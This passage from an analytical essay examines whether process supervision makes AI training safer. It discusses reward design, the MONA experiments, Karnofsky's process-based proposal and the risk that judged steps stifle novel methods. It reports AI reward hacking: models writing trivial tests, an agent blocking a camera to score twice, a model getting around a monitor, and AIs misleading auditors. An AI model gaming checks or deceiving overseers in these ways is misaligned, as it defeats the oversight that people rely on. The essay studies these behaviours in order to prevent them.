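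A reward based on histories still can't express everything a designer might want. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the designer wants a particular action in a situation that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only there produce identical histories, so any reward based on histories must score them equally. "Admit a mistake if you make one" is a rule of this kind for a policy that never makes mistakes. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a function that scores policies directly can still give such policies different scores. In practice, a developer could insert a mistake into the model's working and see what it writes next.

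Limits on how often something happens also cause problems. Suppose a developer wants the most accurate policy that makes a false step in at most 5% of its solutions.

| Policy | Right answers | Solutions with a false step |
|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 4% |
| D | 95% | 8% |
| E | 80% | 0% |

The developer prefers C to D, because D breaks the limit. Suppose C and D are each mixed with E, with a coin toss deciding which of the two policies solves each problem. Mixing C with E gives 85% right answers and 2% false steps, while mixing D with E gives 87.5% and 4%. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the developer prefers the one with D. A reward that scores solutions one at a time can't produce this reversal. If C earns more than D on average, the mixture of C and E must also earn more than the mixture of D and E. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can violate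 one of the four conditions behind their construction.

Putting history into the state therefore works for rules about what happens within a single solution, but not for every rule about a policy.

### The same move in ethics

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar redescription. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. A common objection is that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it does slightly more good. James Dreier's reply, quoted by Brown (2011) in *Consequentialize This*, is to take whatever features of an act a rival theory considers relevant and "build them into the consequences". An outcome then counts as worse because it includes a broken promise. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this method can turn any plausible rival theory into a consequentialist one.

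If every theory could be converted into a form of consequentialism, consequentialism would rule nothing out, and "do what has the best outcome" would mean little more than "do what is right". Brown argues that some theories can't be converted. For example, suppose an option is acceptable if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is acceptable and 80 isn't. With options worth 100, 80 and 60, the cut-off is 80, so 100 and 80 are both acceptable. The first choice requires 100 to rank above 80, and the second requires them to tie, so no single ranking of outcomes can produce both results. Marking solutions relative to the best one in a group would create the same problem.

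Brown also argues that a single ranking can't represent a rule that forbids each person to violate a right even to prevent two violations by others. Many defenders of consequentializing respond by giving each person a separate ranking. Brown replies that this leaves no single good for everyone to maximise.

Even where the conversion works, it may change nothing important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes Dreier's view that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Others object that the conversion gets the explanation backwards. They argue that a broken promise makes an outcome worse only because breaking it was wrong.

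This second objection applies to step labels in practice. A developer can move the standard from the step labels to the outcome test by defining the desired result as "a right answer reached by valid steps", but someone or something must still judge the steps. The 4,096 verifier reports in DeepSeekMath-V2 are part of the work of judging them.

### Every step is the result of smaller steps

A step can also be redescribed as an outcome. In a long solution, 7 × 13 = 91 is one step, but 91 is also the outcome of a smaller calculation, perhaps adding 70 and 21. A judge who checks the step with a calculator is using an outcome test, since the judge checks the product and ignores how the solver found it. Conversely, a whole proof may be one step in a research project whose outcome is a new theory.

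Uesato and colleagues used this in one of their training methods, which treats each step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the process reward model chose the best, and the model continued from there. Each choice was process supervision for the task of writing a solution and outcome supervision for the task of writing one good step.

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe such mixed systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which explains the approach to AI of their research organisation, Ought. They place systems on a spectrum from those that people build from understandable subtasks, with direct supervision of each reasoning step, to those optimised as a whole for their final results. They expect most systems to fall somewhere in between.

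MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level without human games, is an example of an outcome-based system. One of its three networks looks like a model of how the game develops. But training adjusts all three together to improve the program's results and keep them consistent with each other, so none of the networks has to represent the game in a way people would recognise. Dividing a system into parts doesn't make it process-based if only the overall result shapes the parts.

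Stuhlmüller and Byun also give three examples of systems in between:

- A search engine asks separate questions about each page, such as whether its author is an expert. User ratings then determine how much weight each answer gets.
- A question-answering system searches the web, extracts relevant passages and summarises them. People design this sequence, but the system learns to write whichever search queries lead to highly rated answers.
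- A business adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance. When several look equally good, a prediction of long-term results decides between them.

These systems variously use results to set weights, to train one component and to break ties, so a single position on the spectrum doesn't capture how they differ. Ought also discusses Eric Drexler's proposal for AI made up of many services, each with a clear role but trained on its own results. Such a system looks process-based when examined as a whole and outcome-based when examined one service at a time.

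### What redescription leaves unchanged

Renaming a result doesn't change what the judge looked at. To find out what evidence a label depends on, a developer can hold the final answer fixed, change a step and see whether the label changes. The developer can also hold the steps fixed and swap the reference answer, as Yeadon and colleagues did. Having a person label every step isn't enough because, as Uesato and colleagues note, the person may rely on the results.

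Renaming also doesn't change when a label is given. A supervisor who approves an investment in advance has to judge the reasons for it, while one who reviews it a year later knows whether it made money and may mistake a lucky gamble for a wise decision. But a label can come early and still concern only results, as when the supervisor approves whichever investment has the highest forecast profit.

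Training methods differ in whether later results can change the reward for an earlier step. A mistake at step ten can reduce the reward for step two if one score covers the whole solution, but not if each step is its own episode. Part of the safety case for process supervision depends on this difference, because with separate episodes an action gets no extra reward for effects that appear only after someone has rated it.

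Comparing several labels for proofs, programs and Go moves shows that these properties can vary separately:

| Label | Evidence used | Given before the consequences are seen? | Can later results change an earlier step's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2's score for a proof | The text of every step | No | Yes |
| Software tests run once, at the end | What the program does | No | Yes |
| Software tests run after every edit, each edit rewarded separately | What the program does | No | No |
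| A reviewer's approval of each edit before the program runs | The text of the edit | Yes | No |
| The result of a game of Go | Who won | No | Yes |
| The change in predicted winning chance after a Go move, with each move rewarded separately | What a model learned from the results of other games | Yes | No |

The proof score uses the kind of evidence people expect process supervision to use, but the verifier evaluates each step with access to all the later ones, and a fatal gap in the last line lowers the reward for a sound first line. Similarly, if each tactic in a Lean proof is rewarded according to whether the whole proof passes, a sound early tactic loses reward when a later one fails.

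Software tests show that feedback at every step can matter little. Suppose a programmer is asked for a function that sorts lists, but writes one that returns stored answers for the five lists in the tests. The function succeeds if the task was to pass the tests, but fails if the task was to sort lists. Running the tests after every edit would count as process supervision under OpenAI's definition, yet each label would still depend only on the program's output for those five lists, whereas a reviewer who read the edits would see the stored answers.

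A developer could reward each move in Go with a predicted chance of winning, fixed before the game ends, and reasonably describe this as process supervision. But if the prediction accurately estimates the policy's own chance of winning, the label is outcome-determined, like a rollout label. Using a strong human player's opinion instead might not change that. A player who rejects a move because it loses is also predicting the result, perhaps with knowledge that the program lacks. The player applies a separate standard only if they would also reject some moves that win.

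## What the claimed oversight benefit rests on

Several organisations have argued that process supervision makes AI safer as well as better at mathematics. Ought makes the broadest claim, describing the approach as "safety by construction". It worries that outcome measures often can't distinguish what is good from what merely seems good. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to score well, a capable enough system trained on the score will eventually do that. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before seeing any results, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems for the same kind of reason.

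Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) expects several benefits from training AI only on its processes. Human experts would still understand the steps, because an AI would have to justify them to be rewarded. It would not be rewarded for succeeding in inscrutable or harmful ways, and raters would penalise steps towards deception or acquiring resources. Anthropic makes these claims "at least on a conceptual level" and says it wants to learn when mixing process and outcome training causes safety problems.

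OpenAI claims that rewarding approved steps makes a model's reasoning more likely to be interpretable. It also reports a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. But the experiments, by Lightman and colleagues, used step scores only to choose among solutions a model had already generated, so they couldn't show whether training a model on those scores makes its reasoning easier to oversee.

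Uesato and colleagues argue that rating each action separately reduces an agent's incentive to tamper with the source of its own feedback. An assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action instead, a later change in their preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it. Developers could also penalise tampering, but only when they detect it.

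### Four premises

Taken together, these claims rest on four premises:

1. The label on a step doesn't depend on what happened after it.
2. The judge can tell whether the step is acceptable.
3. The steps that the judge reads are the ones that matter.
4. Training doesn't reward a step for later results.

Some of the claims don't depend on every premise. The argument about tampering concerns the effects of actions, so it can hold even if the model's written reasoning is misleading. OpenAI's claim about interpretable reasoning matters little unless the model relies on what it writes.

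### Labels that inherit the flaws of the outcome test

Rollout labels contradict the first premise, because they measure what happens after a step. Suppose an AI is doing the list-sorting task with five test lists. Its first edit can begin either a real sorting algorithm, which it finishes correctly 70% of the time, or a table of stored answers, which always passes. With enough rollouts, the first edit gets a label of about 0.7 if it begins the algorithm and 1.0 if it begins the table.

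These labels favour cheating from the first edit. They are also less noisy than a single final result, so the policy may learn to cheat sooner than it would from outcomes alone. The same applies to tampering with the test, since a rollout that succeeds that way still counts as a success. Adding such step labels does not protect an overseer against a flaw in the outcome test.

A judge can still predict a plan's consequences without breaking the premise. A bad plan is then approved only if it looks good to the judge in advance. If reward depends on observed results instead, a plan can be rewarded even though the judge would have rejected it or never understood it.

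### Judges that a policy can exploit

Judging a process often takes more knowledge than measuring a result. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips. A program can optimise a chip's layout by measuring its power consumption and area, but judging the individual design decisions requires detailed expertise.

Training also tests a judge more severely than an ordinary accuracy test does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model rewards steps for looking plausible, a policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly notes that policies can learn to exploit a reward model's systematic errors.

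A judge can be very accurate before training and still cause this problem. Suppose that on a set of hard problems, 4% of a policy's steps are valid, 95% contain errors and are rejected by the judge, and 1% rely on a plausible but false theorem that the judge accepts. The judge is right about 99% of the steps. If training eliminates the rejected steps and leaves the other two kinds in their original proportions, one step in five will rely on the false theorem, and the judge will accept all of them.

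A policy can also exploit the way a developer combines accurate judgments. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the solution. During training, both the reward and the number of steps kept rising. Padding can raise such a reward. A four-step solution with one bad step has an average score of 0.75, and adding six trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.90. At a weight of 40%, this adds 0.06 to the reward, although the bad step remains. Another reward formula, which divided by the number of steps, led the policy to write everything as a single step.

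### Whether the written steps are the ones that matter

Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which may take place in its neural network. They consider this especially important where a model might be deceptive. A model can reach an answer without using the reasoning it writes, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found on some puzzles. Training pressure on written reasoning can also make it less informative to overseers.

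Ought proposes limiting how much computation and memory a system can use between the steps that people inspect, which would leave less room for hidden reasoning. Developers would have to build this limit into the system, since labelling its steps doesn't impose it.

The premise is easier to satisfy when the steps are actions. If an AI agent's next step is to send an email, the email itself affects the world, whatever reasoning produced it, so a judge who reads it beforehand is judging the right thing. A harmless-looking email could still be part of a harmful plan.

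### Rewarding each step separately

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when earlier steps can't earn reward from later results. It distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that earn the high reward together but wouldn't earn it alone.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In a situation h, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

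r(h, a) + expected later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. MONA instead favours the action with the highest value of

r(h, a) + A(h, a),

where A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn long plans because the overseer looks ahead. It gains nothing in training from a plan whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee, even if the plan is a good one.

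Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about control incentives. They define an agent as having a control incentive over something if its action can affect its reward by affecting that thing. Under ordinary training, the agent has this incentive over the immediate situation and every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it has the incentive only over the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is, but training gives it no reason to set up a hack that would raise its reward later.

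The theorem doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. An agent may take the first step of one because that step looks good on its own, then take the next for the same reason. Lengthening the horizon doesn't have a simple effect. In one problem that Farquhar and colleagues construct, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

### Same rewards, different horizons

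In the paper's main experiments, ordinary training and MONA use the same rewards and differ only in whether rewards for later steps also affect earlier steps.

One experiment trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to solve programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, which another copy of the model rated for validity and correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the proportion of its own tests that the program passed. The reward for the tests had one-tenth the weight of the reward for the program. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

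Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held out. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on the held-out tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

The horizon affects which tests training favours. Suppose that easy and thorough tests are equally correct, so both earn 0.1, and that the model's programs pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Ordinary training gives thorough tests 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and easy tests 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so it favours easy tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither. The thoroughness of MONA's tests therefore presumably came from the model's existing tendencies.

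Ordinary training in this experiment already included a judgment of the test-writing step, and the model still hacked. Farquhar and colleagues explain that step rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning encourage an agent to follow a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward. The agent can satisfy the judge while exploiting the outcome test.

Removing outcome rewards wouldn't fix this if training still added up the judge's ratings. Suppose an assistant can earn a rating of 0.7 in each of ten conversations by helping honestly, or it can use the first conversation to make the user easier to please, which earns 0.6 but raises the next nine ratings to 0.8. Honest help totals 7.0 and influencing the user totals 7.8, so a policy trained on the total learns to influence the user. If each rating affects only its own conversation, honest help earns more in the first conversation,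 0.7 compared with 0.6. Uesato and colleagues' argument about tampering therefore depends on keeping the ratings separate.

The second experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step it took. A camera ended the task when it detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. The agent could instead block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both.

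Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final figures from the original study's published data for a neural network agent. Ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The overseer in this experiment had a large advantage, because its approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizons, but the hack returned at longer ones.

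In a third experiment, ordinary training taught a model to get around a monitor on its work and MONA did not.

### When approval depends on results

Short-sighted training is not enough to prevent multi-step hacks if the approval itself comes from outcomes. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's approval with rollouts. A frozen model finished the task after the agent's first step, and the result it achieved was the agent's reward for that step. The agent learned to write first steps that influenced the frozen model's decision, and the multi-step hack returned.

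Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out labels like Math-Shepherd's as a source of approval. They list six ways for an overseer to decide whether to approve a step, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Basis for approval | Hacks that could still earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task after this step | Steps that only look helpful |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps that only look helpful |
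| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Hacks that the predictor expects to succeed |
| The overseer finishes the task and uses the result | Hacks that the overseer completes without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Any hack that ordinary training would reward |

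The prediction market poses a less obvious risk. Its traders want to forecast the reward correctly, so if they notice that a step sets up a successful hack, they will predict a high reward. The overseer may then approve the step without learning why the traders' forecast was high.

One of the paper's theorems also shows why short-sighted training needs an independent source of approval. If approval equals the future reward that the best policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is also best by the original reward. Farquhar and colleagues present this as evidence that MONA can perform well. But if the original reward has a flaw, the best policy may exploit it. In the grid experiment, approval calculated this way would encourage the agent to block the camera, because blocking it leads to two rewards instead of one.

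In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah received a question about whether MONA simply meant using process feedback without outcome feedback. One of them replied that it also meant not passing rewards backwards in time, which is "a semi-orthogonal axis". Combining the two choices gives four kinds of training:

| Source of the label | Later rewards also count towards earlier steps | Each step earns only its own label |
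|---|---|---|
| Observed results | Reinforcement learning on final answers: the policy gains from flaws in the outcome test | Rollouts as approval: multi-step hacking returned |
| A judge who doesn't see the results | Ordinary reinforcement learning with step rewards: agents still hacked when an outcome reward came later | MONA: no multi-step hacking in the main experiments, but single-step hacks can still pay |

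"Process supervision" can describe training in any of these cells except the one for final answers, but only training that combines an independent judge with separate rewards satisfies both the first and fourth premises.

Even that combination doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a long chain of conditions that returned the expected answer for each test. The researchers penalised long programs to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect and less dangerous than multi-step ones, provided developers choose steps small enough to evaluate. They call this argument pragmatic, and their experiments don't test it for more capable systems.

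### Replacing the ideal overseer

The grid experiment worked with an overseer that knew the right moves. Heath tried replacing it with one that had to learn them. One simple model estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and another the chance that it belonged to the hack. The overseer's approval was the first estimate minus the second.

In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The result is weak evidence that a learned overseer prevents hacking, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath tried most settings only once. Longer training might have improved the agent or brought the hack back.

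The overseer had also learned from examples of the hack. MONA is supposed to help when nobody can recognise the bad strategy, so a stronger test would use an overseer trained without those examples. Heath's experiment still shows that the result with an ideal overseer may not hold for a learned one.

### Which parts of the proposal do the work

The idea behind MONA is older than its name. Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) analyses a version that Holden Karnofsky had proposed. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, credited it mainly to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. When Byrnes later asked, one of MONA's authors said it was the same idea.

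Byrnes's first objection was that every written step is an outcome. An AI working on cheaper laser sensors for cars might think, print a plan, think again and print the next step. Each printout is the result of thinking that nobody observed, even though the series looks like a process to someone reading it. Byrnes called the term "process-based" a "sneaky equivocation between a plan and a hope" because developers can plan to check the printouts but can only hope that nothing else important is happening.

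Byrnes then realised that Karnofsky's proposal doesn't require anyone to understand the thinking. The AI could think for five hours in ways people can't follow, as long as it has no internet access or contact with humans during that time. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. People examine a small fraction of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Each resulting training signal affects only the AI's thinking since its previous step.

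Byrnes lists three things the proposal depends on, which are isolating the AI while it thinks, training it short-sightedly and having a modest aim, and does not include readable reasoning. Karnofsky's version therefore avoids the weakest premise of the wider safety case, that a model's written reasoning is the reasoning that matters, but it also no longer includes the claim that people will understand how the AI thinks.

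The modest aim is to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous actions. For example, an AI might acquire a little money or influence without permission, do better at its task as a result, and be rewarded in a way that makes it more likely to do so again. Under Karnofsky's proposal, this can't happen in the usual way, because the training signal comes before the action has any consequences. Byrnes agrees that this solves the problem. But the training would still teach the AI to make its proposed actions look better than they are, and perhaps to mislead the people checking them. Karnofsky argues that this tendency wouldn't lead to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

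Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about how much danger remains. An AI that predicts what an auditor will approve needs some idea of its proposals' consequences, because auditors care about those too. Byrnes thinks the AI could come to want certain long-term results, since wanting them would usually help it earn approval. In an unfamiliar situation, it might then pursue those results against its overseers' wishes, and a corrective training signal could come too late. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen but considers it noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes.

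Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that an agent may have goals that differ from its reward and take a single step that commits its future selves to those goals. No experiment described here tests for such goals. Byrnes's more pessimistic view also assumes that advanced AI will learn mainly through a kind of reinforcement learning similar to learning in the human brain, and Byrnes says the view may not apply to systems based on language models.

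Byrnes also doubts that auditors could judge the steps well enough for the AI to be useful. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The auditor can see that the question is reasonable, but may not know enough about the project to tell whether it matters. To train the AI to make useful proposals, the auditor has to pick this question out from perhaps a thousand similar ones that wouldn't advance the design. That could require the auditor to repeat much of the work.

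A reader of the MONA blog post raised a related worry, that an agent operating a computer would learn to please its judges without accomplishing anything. One of the authors replied that occasional bad approvals needn't make the agent useless. If the task is to book a table, an overseer might carelessly approve a click on the restaurant's menu, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link. The author also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. This relaxes the rule against using observed consequences, but leads to fewer simple mistakes. Seeing the immediate result would help with a wrong click, but less with the question about bolts, because the supplier's answer might not affect the design until much later.

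## Whether judged steps confine AI to methods people already accept

If step labels are independent of the outcome test, training rewards the steps that the judge accepts. An auditor who can't tell why a question about bolts matters, for example, won't reward an AI for asking it. Some methods that work better than any known one will contain steps that the judge rejects because they look wrong or are too hard to follow. Training then steers the policy away from those methods and towards the ones people already approve of.

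Outcome-determined labels avoid this ceiling, because nobody has to accept a step for it to score well. With independent labels, the height of the ceiling depends on how often the judge rejects good steps and how much each rejection costs. Suppose a familiar method gives the right answer 70% of the time and an unfamiliar one 95% of the time. The judge approves every solution that uses the familiar method, but only a fraction q of those that use the unfamiliar one. If the reward is accuracy plus λ times the approval rate, the totals are

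familiar: 0.70 + λ

unfamiliar: 0.95 + λq.

The familiar method wins once λ(1 − q) is greater than 0.25. If the judge approves 20% of the unfamiliar solutions, a λ of about 0.31 is enough. If the judge approves 80%, λ has to exceed 1.25. If approval is the only reward, the familiar method wins whenever q is below 1.

Longer solutions are more likely to have a sound but unfamiliar step wrongly rejected. If a judge wrongly rejects one such step in ten, and each error is independent, the judge will approve every step of a solution made of ten such steps only 35% of the time.

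### Move 37

The usual example of a good step that people would have rejected comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Its 37th move in the second game went against conventional teaching. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it. A judge who rewarded AlphaGo for playing like a strong human would have discouraged the move.

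AlphaGo started with human examples but was not confined to them. According to Google DeepMind, the program first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. The second stage rewarded winning, so the program could drop human habits that led to losses.

Lee also changed his mind about AlphaGo when he saw the move, and called the program creative. So an expert may see the merit of a move that no expert would have played, although it is easier to praise a move once the program has won than to approve it in advance. Hassabis writes that in the fifth game AlphaGo made an early move that looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea. Until near the end of the game, commentators disagreed about who was ahead. A judge who had to label that move immediately could easily have got it wrong.

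### Learning without human examples

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes how DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of the game and learned entirely by playing against itself. The paper argues against relying on human data partly because it is expensive or unavailable, and partly because even reliable data may limit performance. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

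This is good evidence that a program can surpass human play without human examples. It is weaker evidence about step labels, because imitating people is more restrictive than seeking their approval. A program can imitate only moves that people have played, but a person can approve a move no one has played if they can see that it is good.

The company DeepSeek made a similar argument about language models in 2025. It trained R1-Zero with rewards for right answers and a required format, without first having it imitate worked solutions, because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. Their objections to process reward models were practical and did not depend on good reasoning being beyond human understanding. They argued that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge at scale, and that the model being trained learns to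 exploit the reward model.

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. When the researchers developed its successor, R1, they added a reward for keeping to one language and found that it slightly reduced performance. That loss was small, but a judge who has to approve a model's ideas restricts it much more than a reward for consistent language does.

### What the judge is asking

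Whether judged steps limit new methods depends on the question the judge asks about each step.

| The judge's question | Example | Result for a sound but unfamiliar step |
|---|---|---|
| Is this familiar? | Comparing the step with a reference solution | Scores badly, even if it works |
| Do I see why this helps? | MONA's overseer deciding whether to approve an action | Passes if the judge can follow the reason for it |
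| Does this follow? | Lean checking a tactic | Passes |

The first question limits novelty directly, because it penalises even new routes that people would understand perfectly well.

The second allows anything the judge can understand after seeing it. It would allow Move 37 if a judge like Lee saw the point of it in time.

Asking whether a step follows from earlier ones needn't limit novelty, since a step can follow without resembling anything in a textbook. But labelling instructions often combine this question with others. Under one of PRM800K's rules, a step that follows could still fail because its computation is hard for the reader to check.

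However, a judge who checks only whether a step follows gives little guidance about which step to take. The nearest equivalent in Go is checking whether a move is legal, which doesn't distinguish Move 37 from a legal blunder. Validity was an equally poor guide to the next step in the Game of 24.

The policy needs another source of information about which valid steps are promising. Human understanding does not limit what the policy can learn if that information comes from outcomes, but it does if people supply the information by picking the steps that look promising.

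### Proofs that nobody had understood

The same work can fare differently under the three questions, as a recent proof shows. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by an internal AI model. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximate solutions than a standard technique provides, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The proof came with a certificate from Lean.

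The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) published her first reactions to the paper. She found it so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known impossibility results. It relied on a "completely new bizarre code", built recursively, which was neither of the two codes she might have expected. (A code here represents data with redundancy, so that a test can detect errors.) She still thought a proof might exist using a different code that she considered natural.

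A judge looking for familiar steps would have rejected this construction. One who had to see why each step helped would at least have struggled, since according to Aaronson, humans had so far understood almost none of the released proofs. Lean accepted the proof anyway, because its rules don't require a construction to be natural or a paper to be readable.

This shows that a validity check can accept methods that no person has thought of, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model that found them. Lean also checks only what someone has translated into its language. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the results, notes that some of them have no Lean version and that some of these "could have issues". Readers must either understand the arguments for results without Lean versions or trust another judge.

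### Judging steps without a proof checker

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose an AI that advises doctors recommends combining two drugs that doctors never combine. No formal rules determine whether the recommendation follows from the patient's records, so the judge has to use what is known about the drugs to decide whether the reasoning makes sense. Judging whether a step follows then becomes very similar to judging whether one can see why it helps.

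The judge also has to decide how to label steps they cannot follow. If one in ten of these steps is a real discovery and the rest are plausible nonsense, rejecting them all loses every discovery. Accepting them all rewards nine mistakes for each discovery and may train the model to produce more nonsense. A clinical trial could separate the discoveries from the mistakes, but that would be an outcome test, and patients would bear the risk.

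Model verifiers like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 can also check proofs written in ordinary prose, but they can reject a sound argument that is beyond their ability to evaluate.

### Raising the ceiling

Defenders of process supervision can reply that recognising a good step is easier than inventing it. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If this is typical, judges can supervise policies much more capable than themselves.

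The advantage is smaller for long arguments. In Pandit and colleagues' tests on hard mathematics, the models that were best at judging proofs were roughly the ones that were best at solving hard problems. Moshkovitz was about as well prepared as anyone to recognise a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but still found the paper nearly unreadable.

AI can help with the judging, though. When Moshkovitz asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what one part of the construction was supposed to guarantee, it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper. Researchers have proposed more systematic ways for AI to help. In amplification, a judge breaks a difficult question into smaller ones, AI assistants answer them, and the judge combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite verdicts and point out flaws in each other's case, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend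 than a true one. Either method could let a judge approve steps they couldn't have assessed alone, but the judge then relies on the assistants to answer honestly, or on a debater to notice the important flaw.

People can also learn new methods, so the set of steps they accept isn't fixed. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Fan Hui, a professional Go player who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, first worried about the game's future but later saw the match as the start of a new era.

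In both cases, people learned from something an AI had already done. A policy in training may never complete a new method, because if its judge rejects the first steps, the policy learns to avoid them and never produces the result that would have led the judge to accept them. A developer who wants judges to learn therefore needs another way to show them new methods, such as a separate search that rewards only results.

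### When observers cause conformity

Economists and psychologists have studied how people behave when others judge their methods. In Holmström's model, an employer never loses by observing more about an employee. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an employer can lose by observing more when the employee is an expert who mainly wants to appear able and whose pay cannot depend on what the employer observes.

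In Prat's example, an expert chooses between actions 1 and 0, and the right choice depends on whether the situation is 1 or 0, which are equally likely. Half of all experts are able, but no expert knows whether they are able. Able experts always recognise situation 1 but can only guess in situation 0. The others guess in both situations.

If the employer sees only whether the choice was right, the expert does best by following their own judgment. That judgment is right 3/4 of the time in situation 1, 1/2 in situation 0, and 5/8 overall.

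Now suppose the employer sees the choice as well. If experts still followed their judgment, the employer would estimate the chance that an expert is able as follows:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chose 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Expert chose 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing 1 never looks worse than choosing 0 and sometimes looks better, so an expert whose evidence points to 0 has a reason to choose 1. In the only stable result of Prat's example, experts ignore their evidence, so they are right half the time and the employer learns nothing about which experts are able.

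Watching an expert doesn't always have this effect. If able experts also recognised situation 0 at least 75% of the time, they could follow their evidence even while the employer watched. Prat also finds that fear of failure discourages conformity, so an employer who reliably observes results can safely watch actions more closely. Fox and Van Weelden add in *Costly transparency* that observing results can also do harm when some mistakes are much worse than others, because it can encourage experts to choose whatever is most likely to be right.

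The safety case for process supervision requires the judge to label a step without seeing its results, but in Prat's model this is when watching actions is most likely to cause conformity. The comparison is imperfect because a language model in training has no career to protect. It applies best when the judge treats each step as evidence of competence, for example by asking whether a good mathematician would have written it.

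### Experiments on process and outcome accountability

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people have to justify how they made a decision, from outcome accountability, where only the result counts. Beck (2017), introducing an interview with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, notes that accountability sometimes leads people to conform to their audience's views. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, compared the two kinds of accountability using a task in which people learned to make predictions from several clues. Process accountability led to more errors from following rules too closely, and outcome accountability led to more errors from departing from them too far. The results also depended on how good the rules were and on the group's norms.

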